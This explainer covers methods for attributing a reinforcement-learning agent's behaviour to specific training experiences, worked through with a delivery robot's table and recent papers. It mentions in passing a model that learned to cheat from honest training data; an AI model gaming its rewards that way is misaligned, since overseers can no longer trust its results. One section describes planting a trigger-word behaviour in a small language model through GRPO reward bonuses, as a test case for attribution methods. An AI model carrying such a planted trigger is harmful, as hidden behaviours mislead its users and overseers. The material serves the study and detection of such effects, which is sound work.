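Recalculating the estimate from scratch for every transition would take too long, so they derived formulas that give the exact answer faster. One of their methods estimates an action's value by averaging the outcomes of n similar transitions. Removing a transition with outcome y changes the average by (average − y) / (n − 1). The robot's three shortcut trips at J earned 10, 10 and −20, which average 0. Removing the −20 trip, in which the robot fell, raises the average by (0 + 20) / 2 = 10. Removing one of the successful trips changes it by (0 − 10) / 2 = −5. When an episode has several steps, the formula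 has extra terms for earlier states whose values depend on this one.

A recorded trip can change an estimate without changing the robot's choice. If the robot chose by these averages, it would take the detour, worth 6, over the shortcut, worth 0. Removing a successful shortcut trip would lower the shortcut's estimate by 5, and the robot would still take the detour. Removing the fall would raise that estimate from 0 to 10, so the robot would take the shortcut instead. Gottesman and colleagues wanted to know whether an estimate relied too heavily on a few transitions, so that a doctor could check those transitions. They were not trying to explain choices.

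The researchers tested this on the records of intensive-care patients with dangerously low blood pressure. The policy under evaluation recommended whichever treatment doctors had most often given to similar patients, and the evaluation data contained 6,863 transitions from 346 patient records. Six transitions each changed the estimate by more than 5%. One of them, with an influence of 29%, showed a sharp drop in blood pressure that nobody had treated. The readings before and after it were normal, so an intensive-care doctor concluded that the drop was probably a measurement error or a brief, harmless episode. In another, a patient's condition suddenly worsened but treatment seemed to come one time step late, which the doctor attributed to an error in the recorded time. After they corrected these two records, neither transition was influential any longer.

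A false reading affects the estimate just as a true one would, so an explanation that cites a training event may describe something that never happened. If the robot's −20 had come from a faulty sensor, a replay would still show that trip 5 caused the detour, even though the robot had not fallen.

Influence also depends on the method that uses the data. In a simulation of cancer treatment, Gottesman and colleagues applied three estimators to the same dataset, and each gave a different set of five most influential patient histories. Similarly, the fall's effect on the robot's table depends on the step size. If the step size were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the shortcut's entry after all five trips would be −0.29 and the detour's would be 1.14. The robot would still take the detour, but the margin between the two entries would be 1.43 instead of 10.75.

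Adding up influences can also be misleading. If a patient reaches a good outcome through a particular sequence of transitions, removing any one of them from the data may have the same effect as removing all of them. Each transition then has a high influence, so the total is much greater than the effect of removing the whole sequence. Gottesman and colleagues deal with this by showing the doctor only one transition from such a sequence.

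### Retraining without groups of trajectories

In *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) studied offline learning and explained an agent's decisions by removing whole *trajectories*, which are sequences of states, actions and rewards. According to *TREX* (2026), these larger units are useful because an agent's decision usually results from a sequence of experiences, whereas a conventional machine-learning model can treat its examples as independent.

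Ideally, Deshmukh and colleagues would have found the smallest set of trajectories whose absence changes the decision. There are too many possible sets for this to be practical outside very small problems, so they tested groups of similar trajectories:

1. A sequence model, which is a neural network that processes ordered data, turns each trajectory into a list of numbers.
2. A clustering algorithm groups trajectories with similar lists.
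3. For each group, they train a new policy on all the data except that group, keeping the algorithm, the starting weights and every other setting the same.
4. They compare each new policy's action in the chosen state with the original action, and select the groups whose removal changes it most.
5. If several groups tie, they choose the one whose removal changes a numerical summary of the dataset least.

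They used this method on a small grid with goals and lava, the Atari submarine game Seaquest, and HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The grid had 60 trajectories in 10 groups. In one square the agent moved right, and the method attributed this to three trajectories, only one of which passed through that square. Experiences elsewhere can matter because the value of a square depends on what the agent can reach from it. The 15 groups that Irfan and colleagues found in the state after the decision are another example.

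The results are harder to interpret for the larger problems. Removing a group changed between 2% and 14% of the agent's actions on the grid, but removing any of the eight groups in Seaquest changed between 90% and 94% of them. If almost every action changes whichever group is missing, a change is weak evidence of which group was responsible for a decision. We would also need to know how many actions change when only the random seed is different. Many groups must have tied in Seaquest, so the choice among them depended on the summary of the dataset. The two groups whose removal changed that summary least received 57% of the attributions.

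According to a reproducibility study by Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), one of the main claims of *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories* is that training on fewer trajectories gives a lower estimated value at the start of the task. The original results support this for all 10 groups on the grid, but two of the eight policies in Seaquest and three of the 10 in HalfCheetah had higher estimates than the policy trained on all the data.

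Deshmukh and colleagues also asked 10 people who understood the grid task to pick the trajectory that best explained an action. In 70% of cases, they picked one that the method had identified. In a second task, where people could select several trajectories, about nine of the 10 selected one of the method's two choices, but they selected the other no more often than a random trajectory. The researchers took the disagreements as evidence that people miss the real influences on an agent, but the method could equally have been wrong in those cases. People's opinions can't settle which was wrong, because the method is supposed to find what affected the agent, whether or not it looks relevant to people.

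Later researchers questioned the size and meaning of the groups. Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025) argue in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that a long trajectory can contain several distinct behaviours, so they divide trajectories into shorter segments and attribute actions to those. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) adds that clusters can be hard to interpret. "The agent fell here in episode 435" is much easier to check than "the agent learned this from group 5", even when a developer has named the group something like "submarine bursts".

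### Learning about rewards during training

Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, take a different approach, in which nobody removes any data. They train extra models, called *influence predictors*, at the same time as the agent. Each predictor follows one source of reward, such as reaching the goal or falling down the stairs, and learns from the agent's own experience without affecting what it does. The target for a predictor's estimate U is:

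U(s, a) = |r| + γ max U(s′, a′)

This resembles the target in Q-learning, except that r includes only the predictor's own source of reward. The vertical bars remove the minus sign from a penalty, so U measures how strongly that source affects an action, whether the effect is good or bad.

We could give the robot one predictor for deliveries and another for falls. After the five trips at J, the delivery predictor's value for the shortcut would be 3.75 and the fall predictor's would be 10. Subtracting the fall value from the delivery value gives −6.25, the entry in the robot's table. Unlike the table, the predictors would let us tell that falls lowered the entry, but we still couldn't tell which trip was responsible, or whether the 10 came from one bad fall or several minor ones.

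The 3.75 is also the shortcut's entry in our replay with the penalty removed. For a task with one step, we can therefore use the predictors to separate out the penalty without a log, but we can't use them to work out what would have happened without the trip. In longer tasks the values don't have to add up exactly, because each predictor is calculated using whichever next action gives it the highest value. For the fall predictor, that is the action most strongly connected to a fall, which the agent usually avoids.

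When a user asks why the agent didn't do something else, the system simulates both courses of action and compares the predictors' values along them. It then fills in a template to produce a sentence such as "If I go up, I fear falling down the stairs". Here "fear" stands for a higher predictor value, so the sentence is not evidence that the agent has an emotion, or even that its policy represents stairs.

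Because the predictors are separate from the policy, Alabdulkarim and colleagues checked how well they matched it. In a simple grid, the action with the highest combined value from the predictors was the one the agent chose 72% of the time. In Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, the figure was 73%, even though the predictors' combined values differed from the agent's own values by only about 3% on average. A close estimate of value can still give the wrong action when two options are nearly equal, which is often when people want an explanation.

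In the first of two user studies, 81 people watched the agent in the simple grid and predicted which way it would go. Some coloured shapes carried a penalty, but nobody told the participants which. The researchers arranged for everyone's first prediction to be wrong and then showed most of them one of three kinds of explanation. The proportions who got both of the next two predictions right were:

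| Explanation | Both correct |
|---|---|
| Influence predictors | 86% |
| Average expected reward for each route | 67% |
| Map of the agent's values | 63% |
| None | 55% |

Only the difference between the influence predictors and no explanation was statistically significant. The second study had 96 participants and used Crafter, with new pictures for the objects so that experience with similar games would not help. In the influence-predictor group, 41% of people predicted the agent's choice correctly before seeing an explanation, and 72% did so on a later question. The group that saw only the agent's values stayed at 28%, and the group with no explanation fell from 38% to 34%. People in the influence-predictor group were also better at ranking what mattered most to the agent.

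The studies show that people can predict an agent better when they know which kinds of reward are involved in a choice. None of the explanations mentioned a particular training event, so the studies don't show whether people would benefit from knowing about one. Some participants wanted to know more, and one complained that the descriptions explained what the agent was doing, "but not necessarily why".

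### What developers have to store

All of these methods depend on information that most finished policies don't contain. Developers have to decide to keep it before or during training:

| Method | What they need |
|---|---|
| Exact replay | The starting table and every update in order, with its step size and any event that occurred |
| Retraining without groups | The full dataset, the training algorithm, its settings and the starting weights |
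| Influential transitions | The dataset, the policy under evaluation and the evaluation method |
| Influence predictors | A label for the source of each reward, and the predictors themselves |

Irfan and colleagues could keep a complete record of training because their agent was small. They replayed about 627,000 updates across all six stages, and each involves only a few numbers. They also recorded whether the agent or its teacher had chosen the action, along with the training episode and step, which let them trace a choice to episode 435. A larger system may produce far too much data to keep in full. Even with a complete log, removing one early update from a neural network's training would mean repeating all the later ones, which could take almost as much computation as training the network again. Researchers therefore also use approximate methods, such as the one in *A Snapshot of Influence*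 (2025) for agents that gather their own data.

Influence predictors take up much less space than a full log, but their designers have to choose the categories of reward in advance. If they group stairs and wet floors together as "hazards", nobody can separate the two later without the original data. With a full log, someone could train new predictors after the agent has finished learning.

The log also has to record the parts of each reward, not just the total. The robot's log gives −20 for trip 5. We assumed this was entirely a penalty for falling, so removing it left 0. But suppose the robot got up and delivered the parcel, earning +10 for the delivery and −30 for the fall. Without the penalty, the trip would score 10, the shortcut's entry would be 8.75, and the robot would take the shortcut, so the penalty would be a but-for cause of the detour after all. We could not distinguish these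 two cases from a log that recorded only the total.

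## Tracing when the agent's own actions produce its training data

A replay keeps every later event in the log as it was. That suits a fixed dataset, but an agent that gathers its own data might have acted differently after the change. If the robot had not learned from its fall, it would have made different trips afterwards and logged different events.

"Deleting the fall" can therefore mean two things. We can keep the later trips, as in the replay counterfactual, or send the robot back to J with the altered table and let it gather new experience, which is the *retraining counterfactual*. The fall can matter under one counterfactual but not the other.

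### Ten more trips at J

Suppose training continues for ten trips after the fall, and the robot is now *greedy*, meaning that it always takes the action with the higher entry. Suppose also that each trip by the shortcut has a 20% chance of a fall. The shortcut's average reward is then 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, so the detour, at 6, really is the better route.

After the fall, the shortcut's entry is −6.25 and the robot takes the detour on all ten trips. Each trip earns +6, and together they raise the detour's entry from 4.5 to almost 6. If we replay this log without the fall, the ten recorded detours still raise the detour's entry to almost 6, but the shortcut's entry stays at 7.5. The shortcut then has the higher entry, so the fall passes the but-for test.

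But a greedy robot with 7.5 for the shortcut would never have made those ten detours. It would have kept taking the shortcut until it fell. The chance of at least one fall in ten tries is:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

One fall is enough to restore the detour. Successful trips can only raise the shortcut's entry from 7.5 towards 10, and a fall changes an entry of q to q/2 − 10, so the entry after a fall is between −6.25 and −5. The greedy robot then never tries the shortcut again. Retraining without the logged fall therefore leads to the detour about 89% of the time.

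This is a case of preemption, like Suzy's rock reaching the bottle before Billy's. The fall on trip 5 put the robot on the detour before a later fall could, and prevented any later fall by keeping the robot off the shortcut. If we let everything after trip 5 change, removing the fall lowers the chance of the detour only from 100% to 89%. Halpern's definition lets us remove the fall while holding fixed the fact that the robot didn't fall after trip 5. The robot then stays on the shortcut, so the fall was an actual cause of the detour.

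Replay does much the same, because it keeps ten later trips that contain no falls. It helps us identify the event that actually produced the table. Retraining measures how much the outcome depended on that event, which here was not much.

The outcome depended far more on how often the shortcut fails:

| Chance of a fall on each try | Chance of ending on the detour after retraining without the logged fall |
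|---|---|
| 20% | 89% |
| 10% | 65% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 0% | 0% |

The failure rate is a more stable cause than the fall on trip 5, because it leads to the detour whichever trip the robot falls on. Removing that one fall makes a difference only if the robot also manages not to fall ten times in a row. An engineer who wants the robot to use the shortcut should repair the floor, since retraining without that fall would probably lead to another fall.

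The failure rate also explains only part of the robot's choice. At a 10% failure rate, the shortcut is better on average, but the robot still ends up on the detour 65% of the time because a greedy robot stops taking the shortcut after one fall.

### What we can recover from logs

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) defines these two counterfactuals formally. Training consists of rounds, and the learner's update in each round has a weight, normally 1. A weight of 0 means that the event happened but the learner didn't update on it. If trip 5 has a weight of 0, the robot still fell but learned nothing from it. All events up to and including that round stay the same. Replay then trains the altered learner on the recorded data from later rounds, while *conditional intervention*, Rege's version of retraining, lets it gather new data and averages over the possible results.

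For a small change in the weight, Rege proves that the two effects are related as follows:

retraining effect = average replay effect + Σ (change in the probability of c) × (final result after c)

Here c is a *continuation*, one possible sequence of later events, and the sum covers all continuations. The second term is zero if the later data don't depend on the learner, or if every continuation leads to the same result. We can make the same comparison for the robot by removing the whole update. If we score the final policy 1 for the detour and 0 for the shortcut, the replay effect is −1 and the retraining effect is 0.89 − 1 = −0.11. The difference of 0.89 comes entirely from the new trips.

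Replay can even get the direction of an effect wrong. In Rege's proof, a learner chooses between two arms, like the levers of two slot machines. Arm 1 gives a reward in the first round, which raises the probability of choosing it from 1/4 to 1/2. The update rule divides each reward by the probability of the action that earned it, so rewards for unlikely actions change the policy more. Suppose we replay training with a slightly stronger first update and the same second-round result. Arm 1 is now more likely to be chosen, so a second reward from arm 1 raises its probability by less, and a reward from arm 0 lowers it by more. If the second step is large enough, the final probability of arm 1 is lower than in the original run in both cases.

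If the learner can choose again, however, the stronger first update also makes it more likely to choose arm 1, which outweighs this effect. When both arms always give a reward and the second step size is 1.5, Rege's formulas give about −0.025 for replay and +0.22 for retraining. Rege's informal account instead explains this result by an unrewarded choice that drives the learner towards the better arm. But a reward of zero leaves the policy unchanged in this model, so the proof is more reliable than the informal account.

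Analyzing the log more thoroughly would not always help. Rege proves that the retraining effect can remain unknown even if we know how likely every continuation was for the original learner and what replaying the altered learner through each one would produce. For example, suppose the shortcut fails 20% of the time in one building and 1% in another, and the robot falls on trip 5 in both. In both buildings, the greedy robot then makes ten detours for +6 each, which give no information about how often the shortcut fails. Replay without the fall gives the shortcut in both, but retraining gives the detour 89% of the time in the first building and 10% in the second.

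Rege also identifies conditions under which logs are sufficient:

1. The learner affects later data only through its actions. The situations it meets and the rewards it gets may depend on what it has done, but not directly on its parameters.
2. We know the update rule and the probability that each version of the policy gives to each action.
3. Any continuation that the altered learner could produce was also possible for the original learner. This condition is called *overlap*.
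4. We can calculate the final result of interest from the distribution of the logged data and the learner's final parameters.

We can then reweight each recorded continuation by how much more likely the altered learner was to take the same actions:

weight = product over later rounds of π_altered(a | s) / π_original(a | s)

Suppose the robot is no longer greedy and takes the action with the lower entry on one trip in ten. On trip 6, the robot that learned from its fall takes the shortcut with probability 0.1, so it falls with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Without that lesson, it would take the shortcut with probability 0.9. The weight for the shortcut is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, and the reweighted chance of a fall is 9 × 0.02 = 0.18, which equals the correct chance without the lesson, 0.9 × 0.2. We can't compute this weight for the greedy robot, because after learning from its fall it takes the shortcut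 on trip 6 with probability 0, and we would have to divide by zero.

Even when all four conditions hold, we need the distribution of logs from many runs, because one run contains only one continuation. The first condition can fail in practice, for instance if a trainer tests the policy between rounds and gives a better policy harder tasks. If we don't know the trainer's rule for choosing tasks, we can't work out which tasks the altered policy would have received.

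Replay is a good approximation when the learning rate is small and the policy never makes any action nearly certain or nearly impossible. In the two-armed example, Rege proves that the gap then shrinks with the square of the learning rate. Our robot meets neither condition because its learning rate is 0.5 and it chooses actions greedily.

Between replay and full retraining, there is a range of approximations. We can let the altered learner choose its own actions for L rounds, and after that use the choices that the original learner would have made following the same events. The altered learner continues to update throughout. For the greedy robot without the fall's update, this gives:

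| L | Chance of ending on the detour |
|---|---|
| 0 (replay) | 0% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 10 (full retraining) | 89% |

With L = 1, the robot takes the shortcut once, and only a fall on that trip can put it on the detour. L = 2 already gives the full answer, because two successful trips would also have sent the original robot back to the shortcut, and from then on the two robots make the same choices. The window has to be long enough for the deletion to stop affecting which actions the learner takes.

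### Influence within one round of training

*Proximal policy optimization*, or PPO, is a widely used policy gradient method. In each round, the agent uses its current policy to collect a batch of experience, called the *rollout buffer*, and training updates the policy on that buffer for several steps. Each record includes a state, an action, a reward and an estimated *advantage*, or how much better the action was than the policy's average in that state. The updates make actions with a positive advantage more likely and limit how far the probabilities can move in one round.

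*A Snapshot of Influence* avoids the problem of changing data by looking at one round at a time. It examines how each record in the latest buffer affected the update that followed. Once the policy has filled the buffer, its contents stay fixed for the rest of the round.

They measure influence on one of two targets:

f_action = log π(a | s)

f_return = average of log π(a | s) × Â(s, a)

The first target is for explaining a particular action a in a state s, and the second is for explaining how well the agent learns. In the second target, Â is the estimated advantage, and the average covers experience gathered by the round's starting policy. This target increases when the agent gives more probability to actions that did better than average.

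A gradient lists how much a quantity would change if each parameter increased slightly. Scoring a record involves multiplying the target's gradient by the gradient of the PPO objective for that record, parameter by parameter, and adding up the results at each update that uses the record. For a network with two parameters, a target gradient of (2, 1) and a record gradient of (1, 0) give 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2, so the record pushes the policy towards the target. A record gradient of (−1, 1) gives −1, so that record pushes the policy away from the target.

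They tested this in six environments, including FrozenLake and a driving simulation. In FrozenLake, they compared the estimated advantages with averages from many simulated continuations. The records most harmful to learning often had advantage estimates with the wrong sign and large errors, so training on them rewarded poor actions or discouraged good ones.

In the driving simulation, a policy learned to slow down behind another vehicle. Early in training, the most influential records were those in which slowing down had a positive advantage or another action had a negative one, regardless of traffic. Later, they came from similar situations, in which the car was also close behind another vehicle. Near the end, most influence scores were close to zero and the ranking was largely noise.

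This last stage limits what the method can explain about a finished policy, because once a behaviour is well established, the latest buffer contains little evidence of how it arose. If our robot trained in rounds of five trips, its last buffer would contain only detours. A local method could credit their +6 rewards but could not find the fall, which happened in an earlier round.

The scores are more useful for improving training. When the researchers removed records with negative scores and repeated the round, the agent usually earned more reward. When they filtered the buffer in every round, the agents needed 20% to 67% fewer rounds to match ordinary training. Removing random records made training worse. In the six environments, they tried several filtering rates and reported the best, so those gains may be somewhat optimistic for a new task. They also trained the language model GPT-Neo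 2.7B to produce less toxic text, where filtering removed about half of the data and reduced the total runtime to about a quarter.

Better training doesn't prove that the scores identify the causes of a particular action. The researchers acknowledge that their scores have no clear counterfactual interpretation, mainly because they don't account for how an experience affects the data that later policies gather.

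### Following an experience through later rounds

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, do follow an experience into later rounds. In LunarLander, where an agent has to land a spacecraft, they found records that seemed harmful at first but improved the policy after several more rounds. They define the influence of a record as:

f(policy trained without it) − f(original policy)

The record is one use of an experience in one update. The retraining counterfactual removes this record and then continues training, with the altered policy gathering its own data. Retraining separately for every record would take far too much computation, so RL-IF uses the original run to estimate the results.

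The estimate starts with the small change in the parameters that would follow from giving the record less weight. It then carries this change, Δ, through each later update:

Δ after the update = A × Δ before the update + B × Δ at the start of the round

A represents the *optimization effect*, which is how a difference in the parameters grows or shrinks when the training data stays the same. B represents the *sampling effect*, which arises because a different policy would have gathered different data. Using A alone is an approximate replay. One backward pass through the training run can score all the records.

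RL-IF uses a first-order approximation, which assumes that the effect of removing a record is proportional to the effect of a tiny reduction in its weight. This assumption fails for the greedy robot. If the fall had weight w, the shortcut's entry would be 7.5 − 13.75w, which is below the detour's 4.5 when w is above about 0.22. Reducing the weight from 1 to 0.9 doesn't change the robot's choice, so a first-order estimate of the fall's effect on that choice is zero, even though removing the fall would change it. Policies that assign probabilities to actions usually respond more smoothly.

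Liu and colleagues compared their estimates with real retraining on HalfCheetah and on Ant, another simulated robot. They removed 100 random groups of records, one at a time, and retrained 32 times without each group over two rounds, gathering new data each time. They used groups because a single record has a tiny effect compared with the random variation between runs. On FrozenLake, a much simpler task, they tested single records, using 256 retraining runs. The correlations between estimated and actual effects were:

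| Estimate | Ant (groups) | HalfCheetah (groups) | FrozenLake (single records) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn, a gradient-similarity method | 0.055 | 0.138 | 0.538 |
| RL-IF without the sampling effect | 0.191 | 0.218 | 0.461 |
| RL-IF with the sampling effect | 0.192 | 0.218 | 0.687 |

The figures for Ant and HalfCheetah are rank correlations of about 0.2, which are better than chance but account for only 4% to 5% of the variation in the ranking. Noise in the retraining results may cause some of the mismatch, so even perfect estimates might not reach 1. Still, these correlations are too weak to support a confident claim about which experience caused a given action.

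Including the sampling effect made almost no difference on Ant and HalfCheetah but seemed to help on FrozenLake. The learning rate on FrozenLake was 50 times higher, and from Rege's result we expect a larger gap between replay and retraining when learning steps are large. However, the FrozenLake standard errors were about 0.16 for both TracIn and RL-IF without the sampling effect, so the full method's lead over either could be partly chance.

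Liu and colleagues also used the scores to filter data in windows of up to five rounds, leaving out the sampling effect to save time. Across six tasks, this method needed 45% to 75% as much data as ordinary PPO to reach the same performance. It saved time on four tasks but took slightly longer on Ant and about 16% longer on FrozenLake. On Ant, filtering raised the best average reward from 734 to 1,643. Scores can therefore help remove bad data in bulk even when they match the measured effects only weakly.

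### A planted behaviour in a language model

Knowing in advance which experiences taught a behaviour helps to test whether an attribution method finds them. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behaviour in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, which had to learn to respond to the made-up word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". Nautiyal released the tests as a toolkit called BehaviorTrace.

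The model practised the response on ten worked examples for 200 steps. It then trained for 1,000 steps with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that generates several answers to each prompt (Nautiyal calls each one a *rollout*) and compares their rewards. During the first 200 GRPO steps, half of the answers were eligible for a bonus of 8 if they contained QZXBT. The answers that received the bonus were the known cause that attribution methods should find.

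In an earlier, very similar experiment where the bonus was available throughout training, Nautiyal had retrained the model without the boosted rollouts to check that such answers mattered. The share of 20 test prompts to which the model gave the planted response fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of other rollouts at random made no difference. In the first run, the model still gave the response about 65% of the time without the boosted rollouts, presumably because of the worked examples.

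Several gradient-based methods were about 4.1 to 4.9 times as accurate as chance at finding the boosted rollouts. As a control, Nautiyal also ranked rollouts by gradient size alone, which uses no information about the planted behaviour. This ranking was 4.2 to 4.5 times as accurate as chance, and it matched or beat the best of the other methods in two of the three runs.

The likely reason is how GRPO calculates updates. It computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If four answers all earn 0, their advantages are 0 and there is no update. If one earns a bonus of 8 and the others still earn 0, the average is 2 and the standard deviation is about 3.5, so that answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and the others get about −0.6. The bonus therefore creates large gradients whatever behaviour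 it rewards.

The methods identified the steps in which the model was learning, not the rollouts that taught it the response. Among the early steps that produced an update, every method scored within about 0.03 of chance. Nautiyal stored one combined gradient for each step, so boosted and ordinary rollouts from the same step shared it. As a result, even a perfect ranking of the steps would have scored only about 0.11 above chance.

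Nautiyal therefore calculated separate gradients for individual rollouts at step 100. The training logs did not contain the original text, so the model generated new answers. Nautiyal scored each method on whether it ranked an answer containing QZXBT above one without it from the same group. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

By step 100, between 82% and 93% of the answers contained QZXBT. An answer without it was unusual for this model, so Nautiyal tried ranking answers by *fluency*, the average probability the model assigned to their words. This ranking did at least as well as every gradient method on the same set of answers. In the third run, fluency scored 0.724, compared with 0.669 for the main gradient method. A method can therefore appear to detect the planted behaviour when it is only detecting which answers are typical of the model.

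After adjusting for fluency, the results varied between runs:

| Run | Direction of the gradient | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.486 | 0.726 |
| 2 | 0.624 | 0.524 |
| 3 | 0.629 | 0.737 |

The direction of the gradient should show which behaviour a rollout teaches. This method seemed to work in the second and third runs but not in the first. When Nautiyal generated new answers from the second run's model, the score fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which was no longer distinguishable from chance. Someone who had done only one run could have concluded either that the method works or that it doesn't.

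Results were more consistent for the gradient of the QZXBT tokens alone. Its similarity to a target based on the word's appearances in real answers was 0.230, 0.114 and 0.295, where 0 means no alignment. A target that artificially placed the word at the start of the reply gave values near zero or below. In a long answer, the signal from a few relevant words may be lost among the rest, so scoring short passages may work better than scoring whole rollouts. Nautiyal has shown this alignment only for one invented word, and a behaviour such as flattery would be spread across many words.

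Even a successful result in the rollout test would not establish causation, because the model had never been trained on the new answers. The test measured whether the methods could recognise answers that contained QZXBT, and a text search for the word would do this perfectly. Attribution is most valuable when the cause doesn't resemble the behaviour, as when training on Azarbal's honest programs led a model to cheat.

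### Testing a claim about a training event

Nautiyal turns these problems into a checklist for attribution methods. Together with Rege's distinction and the retraining experiments, it suggests six checks for anyone who claims that certain experiences caused a behaviour:

1. Specify what the counterfactual removes, whether later data can change, and which result it measures.
2. Retrain without the highest-ranked experiences, then without an equal number chosen at random or for their large gradients, and compare the results.
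3. Compare the method with simple rankings, such as gradient size, fluency or a text search.
4. Calculate the best score that the recorded data would allow.
5. Confirm that the gradients cover the relevant parameters and that the target comes from real behaviour.
6. Repeat the test with new training runs and new samples from each model.

The fifth check comes partly from a mistake in an earlier version of BehaviorTrace. Nautiyal had kept only the first 65,536 parameters of each gradient, which covered about 43 entries in the model's vocabulary and missed all the planted words. The corrected version compresses the whole gradient into 65,536 numbers.

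The sixth check can also change the form of the answer. One replay of a fixed log through the robot's table is enough because the result is always the same, but retraining can end differently each time. If someone retrained the greedy robot once without its fall and it ended up on the shortcut, they might conclude that the fall had been decisive, even though only 11% of such runs end there.

The retraining test also has to remove the same data that the claim is about. Nautiyal removed all the boosted rollouts together, so the result supports the claim that the group strengthened the planted response. Removing any one of them might have changed nothing, because the others could have taught the model the same thing.

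## Where the chain of reasons should stop

Suppose an engineer has shown that the fall on trip 5 caused the detour. The building's owner can now ask why the robot fell, and the answer will raise another question. If we keep going back, we get a chain like this:

1. The robot took the detour at J.
2. Its table gave the detour 4.5 and the shortcut −6.25.
3. The update after trip 5 had lowered the shortcut's entry from 7.5.
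4. The robot had fallen on that trip.
5. The floor was slippery, and the reward function scored the trip −20.
6. The owner had left the floor as it was, and the designers had decided to penalise falls.

Someone could still ask why the owner didn't repair the floor, or why the designers took falls so seriously, and could ask "why?" again after every answer. This *regress* doesn't undermine the explanation because, as Lipton pointed out, one event can explain another even if we can't explain the first. The fall explains the detour even if nobody ever finds out why the robot fell. But we still have to choose which link in the chain to give someone who asks, and the choice looks arbitrary unless we have a reason to prefer one link to the next.

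As the chain gets longer, it also includes more causes at each step. In an example from *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments*, a pusher moves a block along a line while an obstacle stands far behind the block. The obstacle could have been in front of the block and stopped it, so under the usual definitions its position is an actual cause of the block's movement, however far away it is. By the same reasoning, the position of every trolley that someone could have parked across the detour is a cause of the robot's arrival.

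Philosophers and psychologists call the choice of one cause among many *causal selection*, the subject of Germund Hesslow's chapter *The problem of causal selection* (1988). Lewis said he had nothing to say about "these principles of invidious discrimination", a remark Woodward quotes in *What Explains Causal Selection?*. Woodward replies that people's selections follow regular patterns and often serve a purpose. Once we specify the question and the purpose, an answer can be objectively correct or incorrect. Accident investigators face the same choice. According to Rasmussen, in *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, identifying an accident's causes afterwards depends on a "pragmatic stop-rule". There are several candidates for such a rule.

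### What the asker doesn't know, and what is unusual

In the second part of *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl define an explanation relative to what someone knows. Roughly, an explanation is a fact that the person is unsure of and that would be an actual cause if true. An onlooker at J can see where the robot is, so we should tell them about the fall. An engineer who has read the log knows about the fall, so we should go on to the slippery floor. Schweder similarly argues that the cause we cite depends on the beliefs and presuppositions of the people asking and answering.

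However, a cause the listener doesn't know about can still be a poor explanation. A child may not know that the robot has motors, and the robot would not have taken the detour without them, so "it has motors" meets the definition. We can exclude this answer by specifying the foil, which here is the shortcut, because the robot would need its motors for that route too.

Another rule is to stop at whatever was abnormal. The psychologists Denis Hilton and Ben Slugoski proposed in 1986 that people cite the condition that stands out against their background knowledge. Hesslow similarly held that we compare the event with cases where it didn't happen and cite the difference. The robot passes J every day but has fallen there only once, so we should stop at the fall.

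Experiments support this rule for effects that need two causes together. In one that Woodward describes, a secretary can't take down an important message because a professor and a member of staff have both taken pens from the desk. Only staff may take them, and people agree more strongly that the professor caused the problem. When either of two causes would have been enough, people prefer the more usual one. Icard and colleagues proposed a formula in 2017 that fits both patterns. For a cause C of an effect E, it is:

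strength = P(no C) × N + P(C) × S

N is the probability that E would not have happened without C, and S is the probability that introducing C would produce E. Suppose half of the robot's trips pass through J and one robot in ten falls there in training. The detour requires both causes, so N is 1 for each. The fall scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, and the location scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. If nine robots in ten fell there in training and only one trip in ten passed through J, the fall would score 0.19 and the location 0.99. "It is at J" would then be the better answer, even though this robot's table and log would be the same.

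People don't always choose the most unusual cause, even when the effect needs more than one. In another experiment that Woodward discusses, a player wins by drawing coloured balls from at least two of three urns, with chances of 1 in 20, 10 in 20 and 19 in 20. She draws a coloured ball from each urn, and people give the second urn the most credit. Woodward suggests that they consider the most likely winning pair, the second and third urns, and choose the one that was less likely to produce a coloured ball.

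The formula also wrongly predicts one result of an experiment with animated balls, in which two balls both had to get past barriers to knock a third through a gate. When the barriers stopped both, the formula predicts that people will blame the ball that usually gets stopped, but they chose each ball half the time. Likewise, when asked why a robot at K that has never fallen isn't taking the detour, people may have no preference between "it isn't at J" and "it hasn't fallen".

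### Human acts and possible repairs

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré observed that we usually stop tracing causes when we reach a voluntary human act, one that is free, deliberate and informed. If someone had oiled the floor at J to make the robot fall, we would name that person as the cause and not look further back to their childhood. Hilton, McClure and Sutton tested this preference in 2010. When every event in a chain was physical, people tended to choose a recent one as the cause, but when an earlier event was a human action, they tended to choose that action.

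Some earlier events only create an opportunity for a later one to cause the outcome. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the example of an accident caused by slipping on ice that formed from the previous day's storm water. The researchers also asked 30 people to explain how programs played the strategy game StarCraft II. Most of the 240 explanations referred to a future action that depended on the current one. People who ask about an agent's action may therefore want to know what it leads to, in which case we don't need to trace its earlier causes.

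The robot's chain contains a counterexample to the rule that explanations should stop at voluntary acts. The designers' decision to penalise falls was free, deliberate and informed. But when we replayed the log without the penalty, the robot still took the detour, so stopping at that decision would give the owner a wrong answer.

People who want to fix something have a different reason to stop. The philosopher R. G. Collingwood described a car that skids on a corner and overturns. The driver cites his speed, the county surveyor the road surface, and the manufacturer the car's design, because each names what he could have changed. Woodward examines the related idea that people select as the cause the best place to intervene. If dry leaves are always around and lit matches are rare, someone who wants a fire should light a match. At J, the owner would stop at the floor and the engineer at the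 table or the training.

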